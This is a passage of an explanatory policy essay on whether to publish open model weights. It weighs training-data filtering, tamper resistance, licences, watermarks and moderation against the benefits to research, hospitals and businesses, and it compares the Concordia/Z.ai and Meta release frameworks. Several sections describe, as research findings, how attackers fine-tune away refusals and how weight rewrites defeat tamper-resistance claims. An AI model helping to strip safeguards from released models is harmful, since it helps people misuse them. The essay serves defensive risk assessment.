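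Filtering training data also seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at changing its behaviour. A model needs exact facts to explain a laboratory method, and only a small share of its training documents contain them, but it can be rude or willing to help a criminal without any specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

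Even for removing knowledge, how well filtering works depends on how it is done. According to *Open Technical Problems*, the filtering that OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective when Wallace and colleagues tested it. Developers' filtering is hard to compare because they rarely publish how much data they removed.

The most serious challenge came in October 2026, when *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 6.9-billion-parameter models. Different sets of weights can produce identical outputs, but some learn faster than others when trained further. With little compute, the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in this way, adding no new information, and it then learned its biology training questions about as well as the unfiltered model. When they rewrote the unfiltered model's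 weights to make it learn more slowly, it looked more resistant to tampering than the filtered one, although it had been trained on the documents the filter removed.

If a rewrite that adds no knowledge can erase the difference, the original test partly measured how the weights happened to be arranged. Accounting for this, Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. They also argue mathematically that removing information can't guarantee slow relearning, because related material left in the training data may leave a model well prepared to learn what was removed.

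Their experiment was small, with 293 training steps and three runs per condition. On questions outside its training set, the rewritten filtered model still scored about six percentage points below the unfiltered one, though with so few runs the gap could be chance. Rosati and colleagues themselves say filtering can still be useful. Filtering remains the most promising safeguard for open weights, since an attacker who removes the refusals still doesn't get the knowledge. But nobody should now treat the 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

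*Open Technical Problems* describes several other gaps. Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. For example, people who defend computers study the same flaws as people who attack them. Filters also have to work in many languages and on images. A larger model may need stricter filtering because it can learn a fact from fewer examples or infer it from harmless ones, and the developer may discover this only after an expensive training run. No one has tested, in large models and on realistic work, whether a model trained without a subject but able to look it up is as useful as one trained on it. Human experts search better than novices, so filtering might still hinder an attacker whose model can search.

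Developers say little about these safeguards. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences, but for none of the ten did it mention training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but an assessor can't give credit for undocumented work.

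### Filters, licences, watermarks and moderation

Users can switch off a filter that comes with the weights, but most people who deploy a model don't want to. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filters for their open models. A hospital that deploys a model, for example, can use a filter to protect against mistakes and abusive visitors. A developer can encourage people to use its filter by including it in the standard installation.

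Licences, too, mainly affect people who obey the law, but a licence that bans harmful uses gives the developer grounds to act against a business that sells an abusive product. To enforce the ban, the developer has to show that the product contains its model. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights, but checking all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and those methods can't yet handle models merged from several others.

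A watermark is a hidden mark that helps identify a model or its output. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, and users can change that software. Others are part of the weights, but ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning or compression can make them undetectable. Watermarks can still help researchers see where a model has spread, but a missing mark does not prove that the text or model came from somewhere else.

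Sites that host models can take down harmful copies, although Hugging Face has struggled to find all the models that break its rules. Moderation may still prevent a good deal of casual misuse. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Many people who would use a ready-made version probably couldn't make one, or wouldn't bother, so hiding or removing these versions should reduce the number of users, though a determined group can still modify the original model.

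These measures can still be useful even if an expert can get around them. Qi and colleagues distinguish between keeping ordinary users from accidentally removing a safeguard and stopping every attacker. If the main danger is thousands of people making abusive images, measures that deter 80% of them prevent a lot of harm. The same measures help much less against a single group making a biological weapon, because that group is probably among the 20% who aren't deterred.

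### Stating the residual risk

Developers often use a word such as "low" to describe the remaining risk, which doesn't tell readers who tried to break the safeguards or how hard they tried. Qi and colleagues point to a better practice in the testing of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

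A claim about a model's safeguards should specify the attacker's skill, data, budget and time. It should also account for the weights staying public permanently. Suppose a model with no working safeguards would lead to 40 successful crimes of some kind a year, and leaving out the relevant knowledge cuts this to 4. The lower figure holds only until someone restores the knowledge and publishes the result. If the chance of this is 20% each year, the chance that it has happened after five years is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The expected number of crimes is then about 28 a year (0.33 × 4 + 0.67 × 40).

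The 20% is the least certain number in this calculation. If it should be 5%, the expected figure after five years is about 12 crimes a year, and if it should be 50%, about 39. Given the disagreement between O'Brien's and Rosati's teams, a range this wide would be more appropriate than a single figure for a safeguard based on filtering.

The average is also an unlikely outcome. Once a restored copy is public, everyone can use it, so the real number will probably be close to either 4 or 40. A developer should report both outcomes with the odds of each, then compare them with the baseline. If criminals could already commit 30 of these crimes a year with existing models, they would keep using those models while the safeguard held, and the release would add about 10 crimes a year after it failed.

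A developer could report all of this in a short statement. For example, the developer might say that three specialists with public documents and $10,000 of computing spent four weeks trying to restore the missing knowledge, and that the model still scored below existing open-weight models. The developer would add that nobody had tested the model against a team with unpublished laboratory data, and would estimate the chance of someone publishing a restored copy within a year at between 5% and 50%.

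## Estimating the benefits of release

A developer that has put a range on the residual risk needs an equally rigorous estimate of the benefits to compare with it. The estimate should specify who would gain, how, by how much, and what they would have had without the release. Claims like "open models promote innovation" and "the remaining risk is low" are too vague to be useful.

That last item often shrinks the number most. Suppose the developer of the pharmacists' assistant expects 200 hospitals to download the weights and each to save 1,000 hours of staff time a year. That looks like a benefit of 200,000 hours, but most of these hospitals have other options. (The figures are invented.)

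| Hospitals | What they would use without the release | Hours saved anyway, each | Hours the release adds, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | An existing open model | 900 | 12,000 |
| 50 | The developer's website | 1,000 | 0 |
| 30 | No AI, because their records can't leave the building and existing open models are too weak for their work | 0 | 30,000 |

The release adds 42,000 hours a year, about a fifth of the first figure, and 30 hospitals account for most of it. If another developer will publish an equally good model in six months, the total benefit is only about 21,000 hours. A developer that lowers its estimate of harm because a rival model is coming has to lower its estimate of benefit too.

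### Research and auditing

Research is the benefit with the best evidence. In the CSET study *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families, and found 258 that used a model in a way that needed its weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of these 258 papers, examined its internals in 27%, compressed it to run on cheaper hardware in 27%, and modified it in some other way in 16%. Less often, they continued a model's general training on large amounts of new text (8%), combined several models (8%) or tested hardware (1%).

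They also read 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. All relied on sending prompts and studying the answers, and none fine-tuned the model. In a separate search, they found eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's service. That service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data by default and reported only three measures of training progress. Most of the studies that fine-tuned or examined open models could not have been done through it.

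The study excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so 67% is a share of the papers that needed weights and doesn't measure how common such papers are. The study also covers only published work and models released by April 2024. Most importantly, it doesn't estimate what the researchers would have done without a particular model. Someone who fine-tuned Mistral could often have fine-tuned Llama 3 instead. So the study is strong evidence that research needs some open weights, but much weaker evidence about what one more release would add.

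Some of the most influential work used small, old models. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a cheaper way to adapt models, and their paper has more than 4,000 citations. A 2022 paper also used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way for models to handle long texts, and at least seven other papers in the sample adopted the method. A developer whose largest model is too dangerous to release may therefore be able to provide much of the research benefit by releasing a smaller one. The main exception is research on abilities that only the strongest models have.

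Whether a closed model is good enough depends on what a scientist wants to claim. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with closed models.

1. The model may change or disappear. When researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, the scores of the March 2023 and June 2023 versions differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the comparison.
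2. Researchers can't tell which part of the product produced an answer. A hidden calculator, for example, would make the model inside look better at arithmetic than it is.
3. The service returns text and little else. Suppose a camper who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater with something. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and to "water". Both are unlikely first choices, so the generated text won't reveal the difference, and a model can't reliably report its own probabilities when asked.

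The third problem also affects practical uses. A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis would want to know how confident the model is, and most methods for estimating this need the probabilities.

Research on closed models can still support some claims despite all three problems. Researchers can use a closed model to show that an AI system can do something at all, or to produce a mathematical proof that others then check. A closed model is also the right one to study for learning how a popular product affects its users. But Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need open weights to measure a model's behaviour reliably or compare it with another's, at least given what closed services now offer.

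To find out why a model learned something, researchers often need its training data, its training code, or checkpoints saved during training, as well as its weights. They also need the training data to check whether the model had already seen the questions used to test it. The Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM projects publish all of these, whereas none of the eight model families in the CSET study came with public pretraining data. A developer that publishes only weights shouldn't claim the benefits of research into training data.

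Similarly, auditors who want to find out how a hospital's chatbot treats patients have to test the whole chatbot, including its prompt and filters, not just the weights.

### What companies and public services gain

Some of the best recent figures on business use come from an investigation published in November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, who consider much of this use dangerous. It covered American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main numbers. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid the developers anything,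 so spending figures greatly understate the use of these models.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises findings that the companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. But heavy use doesn't prove a large marginal benefit. DoorDash said it could replace the models almost immediately in most of its uses, which suggests that the next-best option is nearly as good for those. It would need six months to replace one model that it had built into a larger system. That delay shows how much DoorDash now depends on the model, which may be quite different from how much it gained by choosing it.

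The chairs call the trend a security risk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss, and that companies can build them into other products without disclosing their origin. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. The chairs want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. They also want American developers to release competitive open-weight models, so they object more to the weights' origin than to open weights in general. An assessor should record the benefit to Airbnb and the security risk separately, because a single net figure would hide both.

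Low prices are a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to Fortune's figures in *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Fable therefore cost 57 times as much per word as DeepSeek's model. But a weaker model may need more words or attempts to finish a job, and may not finish it at all, so the cost of completed work is a better measure. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost about 60% less than Claude Opus 4.6 on security tasks that both models always solved.

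Mixing models may save more money than replacing one with another. Anysphere, which makes the coding product Cursor, priced the job of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with the work split between Opus 4.8 and Anysphere's own model, Composer. Because Anysphere sells Composer, a buyer would want to repeat the test on its own work.

Low prices for open-weight models don't come only from openness. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing. Their prices could rise, but other companies could then host the published weights and charge less, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

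A hospital that runs a model on hardware it controls may not save money. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the cost of renting suitable Google hardware at $29,000 a month for the full version of Kimi K2 and $6,500 for a compressed one. At the price above, $6,500 would buy about 1.5 billion tokens of output from GLM-5.2, excluding input charges. A customer would have to generate about 570 tokens a second continuously to use that many in a month. UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary of OECD research, similarly reports that closed services are cheaper for small workloads, while open models can be much cheaper for large organisations with the skills to run them.

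A single hospital will usually run its own model for privacy, so an estimate of the benefit should not include savings the hospital won't make. A mid-sized model of up to 32 billion parameters costs about $500 a month to run in compressed form, which many hospitals could afford. If a model of that size is good enough, releasing a giant one adds little to the privacy benefit.

Open weights also let people adapt models to tasks and languages that the developer neglected. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who trained GPT-2 on a large body of Spanish text and Llama 2 on Chinese instructions. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Researchers at Cairo University combined a model that reads chest X-rays with a language model that drafts the radiologist's report. These projects needed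 the developers' weights and the users' own data, but did not require developers to publish their training data.

### Competition, independence and power

When only a few companies sell access to strong models, they can charge much more than the models cost to run. MIT Sloan considers high markups "all but inevitable" in such a market. Open models let many hosts compete to run the same weights. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, makes this argument in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, but also finds that companies underuse open models even when switching would save them money. Estimates of the benefits should therefore be based on how many people will probably use a model, which may be far fewer than could use it.

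The benefit to the public is smaller than customers' savings. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a closed model that costs its provider $400,000 to run, then switches to an open model that costs $300,000 to run. The company saves $700,000, but $600,000 of that is profit the provider loses. The real saving in resources is $100,000, plus the value of any new uses the lower price makes possible.

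The broadest economic evidence comes from the OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a 2026 discussion paper for the G7. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the OECD found that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed models at launch, often at a much lower price. It also found that, among the 33 countries it analysed, those with more open-source AI activity had higher economic growth.

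Neither finding is much help in judging a particular release. An open model with 90% of a closed model's score might handle every routine task and fail at all the difficult ones, so its value depends on the job. For the growth finding, the OECD measured openness by contributions to GitHub, where programmers share code. Growth may itself increase those contributions, by producing more programmers with time to contribute. The OECD also left risks out of the paper, and a G7 statement that draws on it, published by the G7 Information Centre, leaves them to future work.

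Governments also want models that no foreign company can switch off, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy. The Tony Blair Institute argues that most of the value of AI will come from deploying and adapting it, in which case a country could do well without training a leading model itself. But a downloaded copy doesn't give the country the next version, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. To build its own successor, a country would need training code, data, skilled people and a great deal of computing power.

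Open weights can also reduce the concentration of power, since customers and governments that have a copy can refuse a developer's terms. Some people argue that this also lowers the risk of an AI takeover. But most people who want to use a very large model still depend on whoever owns the hardware, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. The benefit is real but very hard to quantify, so an assessor can reasonably describe the mechanism without estimating its size.

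Some of the gains go to the developer. More than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers may also start charging once customers depend on their models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

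A developer can count these gains in its own business plan, but they are a poor reason for the public to accept a risk. However, if developers earn nothing from releasing weights, they may stop, and the public would lose future benefits. According to Hedlin, some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors see little profit in free weights.

### Defence against attacks

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help. This is a clear example of a benefit that closed models failed to provide. Investigators may have to ask the same questions about malicious code as attackers would, so a closed service may refuse both.

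The benefit of releasing GLM-5.2 itself is harder to estimate. Other open-weight models were available, so its marginal benefit is how much more it helped than the best of them would have, perhaps measured in hours of investigation or damage avoided. The benefit of having at least one capable open model was probably much larger. A closed developer could also have approved Hugging Face's security staff, but that would have helped only if the approval was in place before the breach or came through within hours. A single case shows that the benefit exists, but not how often it occurs.

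Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, reports that GLM models have uncovered over 2,400 security flaws, including some in the widely used Linux kernel. It says more than 1,000 of the flaws are of critical or high severity. Finding them could be a large benefit if people fix them. But Z.ai can search for flaws without publishing weights, and it also offers to scan open-source projects with a GLM model. An assessor should credit a release only with the flaws that defenders find because they have their own copies of the weights.

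### Could restricted access do the same?

Under structured access, a developer gives chosen users deeper access on certain conditions, without publishing the weights. A benefit that structured access would deliver is not a reason to publish them. In the table, I roughly match benefits to components and to structured access.

| Benefit | Components it needs | Could structured access provide it? |
|---|---|---|
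| Showing that a model can do something | None; an ordinary hosted service is enough | Yes |
| Measuring and comparing models reliably | Weights, inference code | Mostly, if the provider keeps fixed versions and reveals probabilities |
| Studying a model's internals | Weights, inference code | Partly, through a service that exposes them |
| Explaining what a model learned from its training | Weights, training data, snapshots, often training code | Only if the developer opens all of these |
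| Keeping records on site | Weights, inference code | Yes, if the developer supplies a copy under contract and trusts the customer to guard it |
| Adapting a model to a language or trade | Weights, fine-tuning code; the base checkpoint helps | Often, unless the user's data is too large or too private to upload |
| Price competition between hosts | Weights, inference code, a licence that allows commercial use | Hardly, because the developer still chooses the hosts |
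| Investigating attacks | Weights, inference code, agent software | Yes, for defenders approved in time |
| National independence | Weights, inference code; training code and data for a successor | No |

Supporters of structured access can point out that many researchers couldn't run a large model even if they had the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart already let researchers study the internals of widely used open models on shared hardware. In principle, a closed developer could offer similar access to its own model.

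Michaelov and colleagues want closed-model providers to let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances of both, but they know of none that does. They also want researchers to be able to run the model without the surrounding product. Developers are reluctant, according to Miller and colleagues, because deeper access could expose trade secrets and weaken their position against competitors. An assessor should therefore compare releasing the weights with the access that the developer has committed to provide, and give no credit for access it has only proposed when arguing against release.

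The strongest argument against relying on structured access is that the developer can withdraw it. During the CSET study, OpenAI changed its fine-tuning service twice, and the second time it halved the amount of data a user could upload. If there is a 10% chance each year that a provider will make a change that ruins a long experiment, a five-year experiment has a 59% chance of surviving (0.9⁵). A researcher with a copy of the weights doesn't face that risk and doesn't need the developer's permission to study something that might embarrass it.

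The owner of a copy has to maintain it, and the copy falls behind newer models. Access that can be withdrawn may be just as good for a two-week test of a new model, but it is much worse for a hospital that would have to rebuild its systems if it lost access, or for a government worried about sanctions.

### A template for one benefit

It helps to fill in a separate sheet for each benefit and check that no saving appears on two sheets. The example covers the 30 hospitals that would otherwise have no AI, again with invented figures.

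| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The people likely to use the release | 30 hospitals that keep all records on site |
| Mechanism | How the release helps them | Pharmacists check prescriptions with a local model |
| Components | The least the developer must publish | Weights and inference code |
| Without the release | Their best alternative | Checking by hand |
| Gross size | Gain per user and in total | 1,000 hours each, 30,000 a year |
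| Obstacles | Users who lack hardware, skills or legal permission | 5 hospitals have nobody to run it, leaving 25,000 hours |
| Cost to users | What they pay to get the benefit | About $6,000 a year each for hardware, plus staff time |
| Structured access | The part that a firm offer of restricted access would deliver | 15 hospitals would accept a copy under contract, leaving 10,000 hours |
| Duration | How long until an equal alternative arrives | Six months, leaving 5,000 hours |
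| Who keeps the gain | Public gains, with the developer's recorded separately | Hospitals and patients; the developer gains publicity |
| Evidence and range | The source of the numbers and how wrong they could be | Interviews with 12 hospitals; 2,000 to 8,000 hours |
| What would change it | A finding that would make the estimate obsolete | A rival publishes a suitable model next month |

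## Weighing the risks against the benefits

The developer of the pharmacists' assistant now estimates that releasing the weights would save hospitals 2,000 to 8,000 hours of work and add some number of poisonings, scams and other crimes. Because these estimates are in different units, the developer still needs a rule for deciding whether the time saved justifies the additional crimes.

### Limits and comparisons

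One possible rule sets a limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the developer keeps the weights private no matter how many hospitals want them. Another rule multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and allows the release if the total gains are larger than the total losses.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for setting these thresholds in advance. Nobody has good data on how likely rare disasters are, so estimates may be too wide to base a decision on, and a safeguard introduced after a pandemic comes too late. They would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds as long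 as these leave a margin of safety. For weights that a developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability, because attackers can defeat nearly all current safeguards.

Raman and colleagues also consider what to do with an uncertain test result. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 10 percentage points on how much a model may raise novices' success at a dangerous task. A trial finds a rise of 8 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 14. The model passes if the developer judges it by the average, but fails if the developer uses the top of the range. In such a case, they recommend running a larger trial.

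Limits on harm can forbid a release that would save lives. If a model would contribute to 10 deaths a year through misuse but prevent 1,000 by catching prescription errors, a limit of five deaths a year would block it. Defenders of limits can reply that a developer with a product to launch can easily convince itself that the release would save 1,000 lives, and that a number fixed beforehand is harder to argue with. This reply is persuasive for catastrophes but much weaker for ordinary harms that people can measure and put right.

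Setting a limit still requires weighing risks against benefits, because choosing 10 points instead of 5 is a decision about how much risk the benefits of AI are worth. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that limits on a model's capabilities implicitly involve such decisions.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

*Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Tse and colleagues tried to supply one in November 2026. Their framework is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

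The framework takes its limits from an earlier one by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting close to a red line. Tse and colleagues then adjust these limits for open weights based on four factors. A model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software can illustrate these factors.

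The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what rules. A developer running the model on its own servers could reserve this kind of work for verified security staff. A downloaded copy can run anywhere without that restriction, so the same skill is more likely to cause harm.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model. Releasing the weights makes them available at once to all four groups of people that Tse and colleagues distinguish: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors.

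Enabling capability is what the model makes possible without safeguards. For open weights, that is the most a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by modifying it, so the worst-case tests apply here. Capabilities that would help attackers past a bottleneck deserve particular attention. For example, if ransomware gangs can already find flaws but struggle to turn them into working attacks, a model's skill at writing attacks matters more than its skill at finding flaws.

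Societal resilience is society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm done with AI. A hospital's resilience depends on how quickly it installs security updates and whether it keeps usable backups. Resilience to biological threats depends partly on whether companies that make DNA to order check what customers order.

Environment, threat source and capability together determine how much danger a release creates. The release crosses the threshold when this danger exceeds what society can absorb. Suppose gangs could use the model to shut down 30 hospitals a month. The release is below the threshold if emergency teams can restore 40 a month, but above it if they can restore only 20. A developer could therefore make a release acceptable without changing the model, for instance by first helping hospitals repair their software.

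The result of the assessment puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that others have modified | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and from hosting sites | Widens access in stages, admits approved users only, or hosts the model while it evaluates a weight release |
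| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Open weights make the most difference in the yellow zone, because the usual measures there, such as identity checks and request filters, don't work on a downloaded copy. The framework therefore allows immediate, unrestricted download only in the green zone. If a model turns out after release to be in the red zone, other companies and public bodies have to limit the damage.

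### What the framework leaves open

Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions but give no formula or weights for combining them. Two careful assessors could easily place the same model in different zones. One might point to hospitals that take a year to repair their software, and the other to the help that open weights give defenders, which Tse and colleagues count as an increase in resilience. So a developer that wants to publish can argue that the release itself raises the threshold. Tse and colleagues add that this holds only if defences improve and spread faster than the models and attackers do, but they don't explain how to measure either speed.

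The framework also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", although people in any country can download the weights. A wave of attacks that Swiss hospitals could absorb might overwhelm hospitals in a poorer country. It would be safer to assess the resilience of the least prepared country that attackers are likely to target.

Benefits have their own chapter but hardly affect the zones, except through the help that open models give defenders. Tse and colleagues still tell developers to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefit, and accept that different actors will reach different conclusions. In practice, the framework sets limits and leaves each developer to compare risks and benefits in its own way.

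The framework recommends the most intensive testing for models that outperform the best closed models, and lighter checks for models well below them. The lighter checks could miss a lot, because a model well behind the leaders may still be dangerous if the leaders are advancing quickly. The framework also recommends a periodic review of cumulative risk, which would catch some of what these checks miss.

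The list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Tse and colleagues say they found no substantial evidence that open weights make this more likely, and promise to add the risk if such evidence appears.

Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own models and so has an interest in a standard it can meet. The framework also uses Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 to illustrate good practice. Concordia AI has earned money from another developer of open-weight models, DeepSeek, which commissioned its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two agreed beforehand on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. These ties don't make the framework wrong, and its yellow zone is stricter than a company eager to publish everything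 would have chosen. But a standard without numbers is easy to pass, so the best test of the framework will be whether it ever leads Z.ai to withhold a model.

### How Meta sets its thresholds

Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, has taken a more detailed approach. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (current version April 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each area, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests how much a model would contribute to each scenario before safeguards are applied.

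A model that couldn't contribute substantially to any scenario is "moderate or lower", and Meta may deploy it. A model whose deployment could contribute substantially to one is "high", and Meta may deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. A model is "critical" if even developing it further could contribute substantially to a scenario, or if its deployment would be the essential factor in a catastrophe and Meta has no way to reduce that risk.

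The first version, from February 2025, had blunter instructions. According to the change log, the action for critical models has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But the main standard used to be much harder to meet, because a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe rather than contribute substantially to one. More models should therefore reach the high level, though fewer of them will have to stay unreleased.

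Meta says the same standards apply to open, API and closed deployments, but its tests differ. Before publishing weights, Meta assumes that attackers will retrain the model, so it trains the model in dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. Since refusals rarely survive retraining, a high-risk model should be unlikely to qualify for open release unless it lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether. Yet Meta's published example of an acceptable result is much less demanding. On one biology test, the model has to respond safely to at least 80% of requests, and to 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks. Meta gives no matching figure for a retrained model.

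Meta uses two baselines. It covers an outcome only if nobody could currently cause it without general-purpose AI, so rival models don't affect which outcomes it covers. But when Meta runs trials of how much a model helps people, the comparison group may use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet, so a stronger rival can make a new Meta model look less dangerous. Tse and colleagues compare a release with existing tools and closed models, so their baseline can also rise as those improve.

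Meta devotes less than a page to the benefits. It writes that it considers them in its decisions and that some subjectivity is unavoidable, but it offers no method for weighing them against the risks. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision.

### A comparison in numbers

Suppose releasing a model's weights brings 100 units of benefit in the first year and carries a 2% chance of a loss of 5,000 units. The expected loss is 100 units (0.02 × 5,000), so the release has an expected value of 0, and a developer deciding on that basis would be indifferent between releasing the weights and withholding them.

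Now suppose the developer can delay release by three months to run more tests, losing a quarter of the year's benefit. If the tests always detect a dangerous model and never raise a false alarm, the developer publishes in the 98% of cases where the model is safe and gains 75 units each time. Waiting is worth 73.5 units on average (0.98 × 75).

Real tests miss some dangerous models. If tests catch only half of them, the developer publishes 99% of the time and suffers the loss 1% of the time. Waiting is then worth 24.25 (0.99 × 75 − 0.01 × 5,000), which is still better than releasing at once, and it stays better as long as the tests catch at least about a quarter of the dangerous models. False alarms matter less here. If the tests caught every dangerous model but also blocked 10% of safe ones, waiting would be worth about 66.

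Now suppose similar models from other developers would cause 80% of the harm anyway. The release then adds a possible loss of only 1,000 units, or an expected loss of 20. Releasing now is worth 80, and waiting for the perfect test is still worth 73.5. Releasing now is better because the tests can prevent at most 20 units of expected harm, while the delay loses 25 units of benefit.

That calculation favors publishing, but it leaves out the benefit that similar models would presumably bring if they would cause 80% of the harm. If they would also bring 80% of the benefit, the release adds only 20 units of benefit, and releasing now is worth 0 again. A three-month delay would then lose 5 of those units, so waiting is worth 14.7 (0.98 × 15).

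| What other models would bring anyway | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 73.5 |
| 80% of the harm | 80 | 73.5 |
| 80% of the harm and 80% of the benefit | 0 | 14.7 |

Risks and benefits must therefore both be discounted by what other models already provide, though the percentage can differ for each. Existing models might already give criminals 80% of what they would get from the new one while being almost useless to clinics that work in Swahili. If other models would supply only 10% of the benefit, releasing now would be worth 70 and waiting about 66, so the developer would have a sound reason to release the weights.

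The example also shows why people want limits. In the original case, releasing at once is worth 50 if the chance of disaster is 1% instead of 2%, and −100 if the chance is 4%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance of something that has never happened. Expected value also treats a 2% chance of losing 5,000 units the same as a one-in-50,000 chance of losing 5 million, although the larger loss might be one that a society never recovers from. It is sensible to compare gains and losses for harms that people can estimate and repair, and to reserve limits for the few outcomes that they can neither estimate nor repair.

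### Three positions on open weights

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a statement opposing a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the attackers he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

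Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. To prevent that, he wants controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. His second fear is misuse of powerful models and flaws in their behaviour. To address this, he proposes mandatory tests of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, which is whether a model does what people intend.

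This proposal is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand whether open models are more dangerous. The tests would help show this. It is incomplete as a decision rule, though. A test can measure what a model does, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, and Amodei's statement gives no threshold.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 24 other initial signatories, urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Three days later, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced an alliance to build open security tools. The strongest version of their case is that determined attackers will obtain advanced AI whether or not developers publish weights, so defenders need comparable models that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one breach or hidden fault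 could affect everybody at once.

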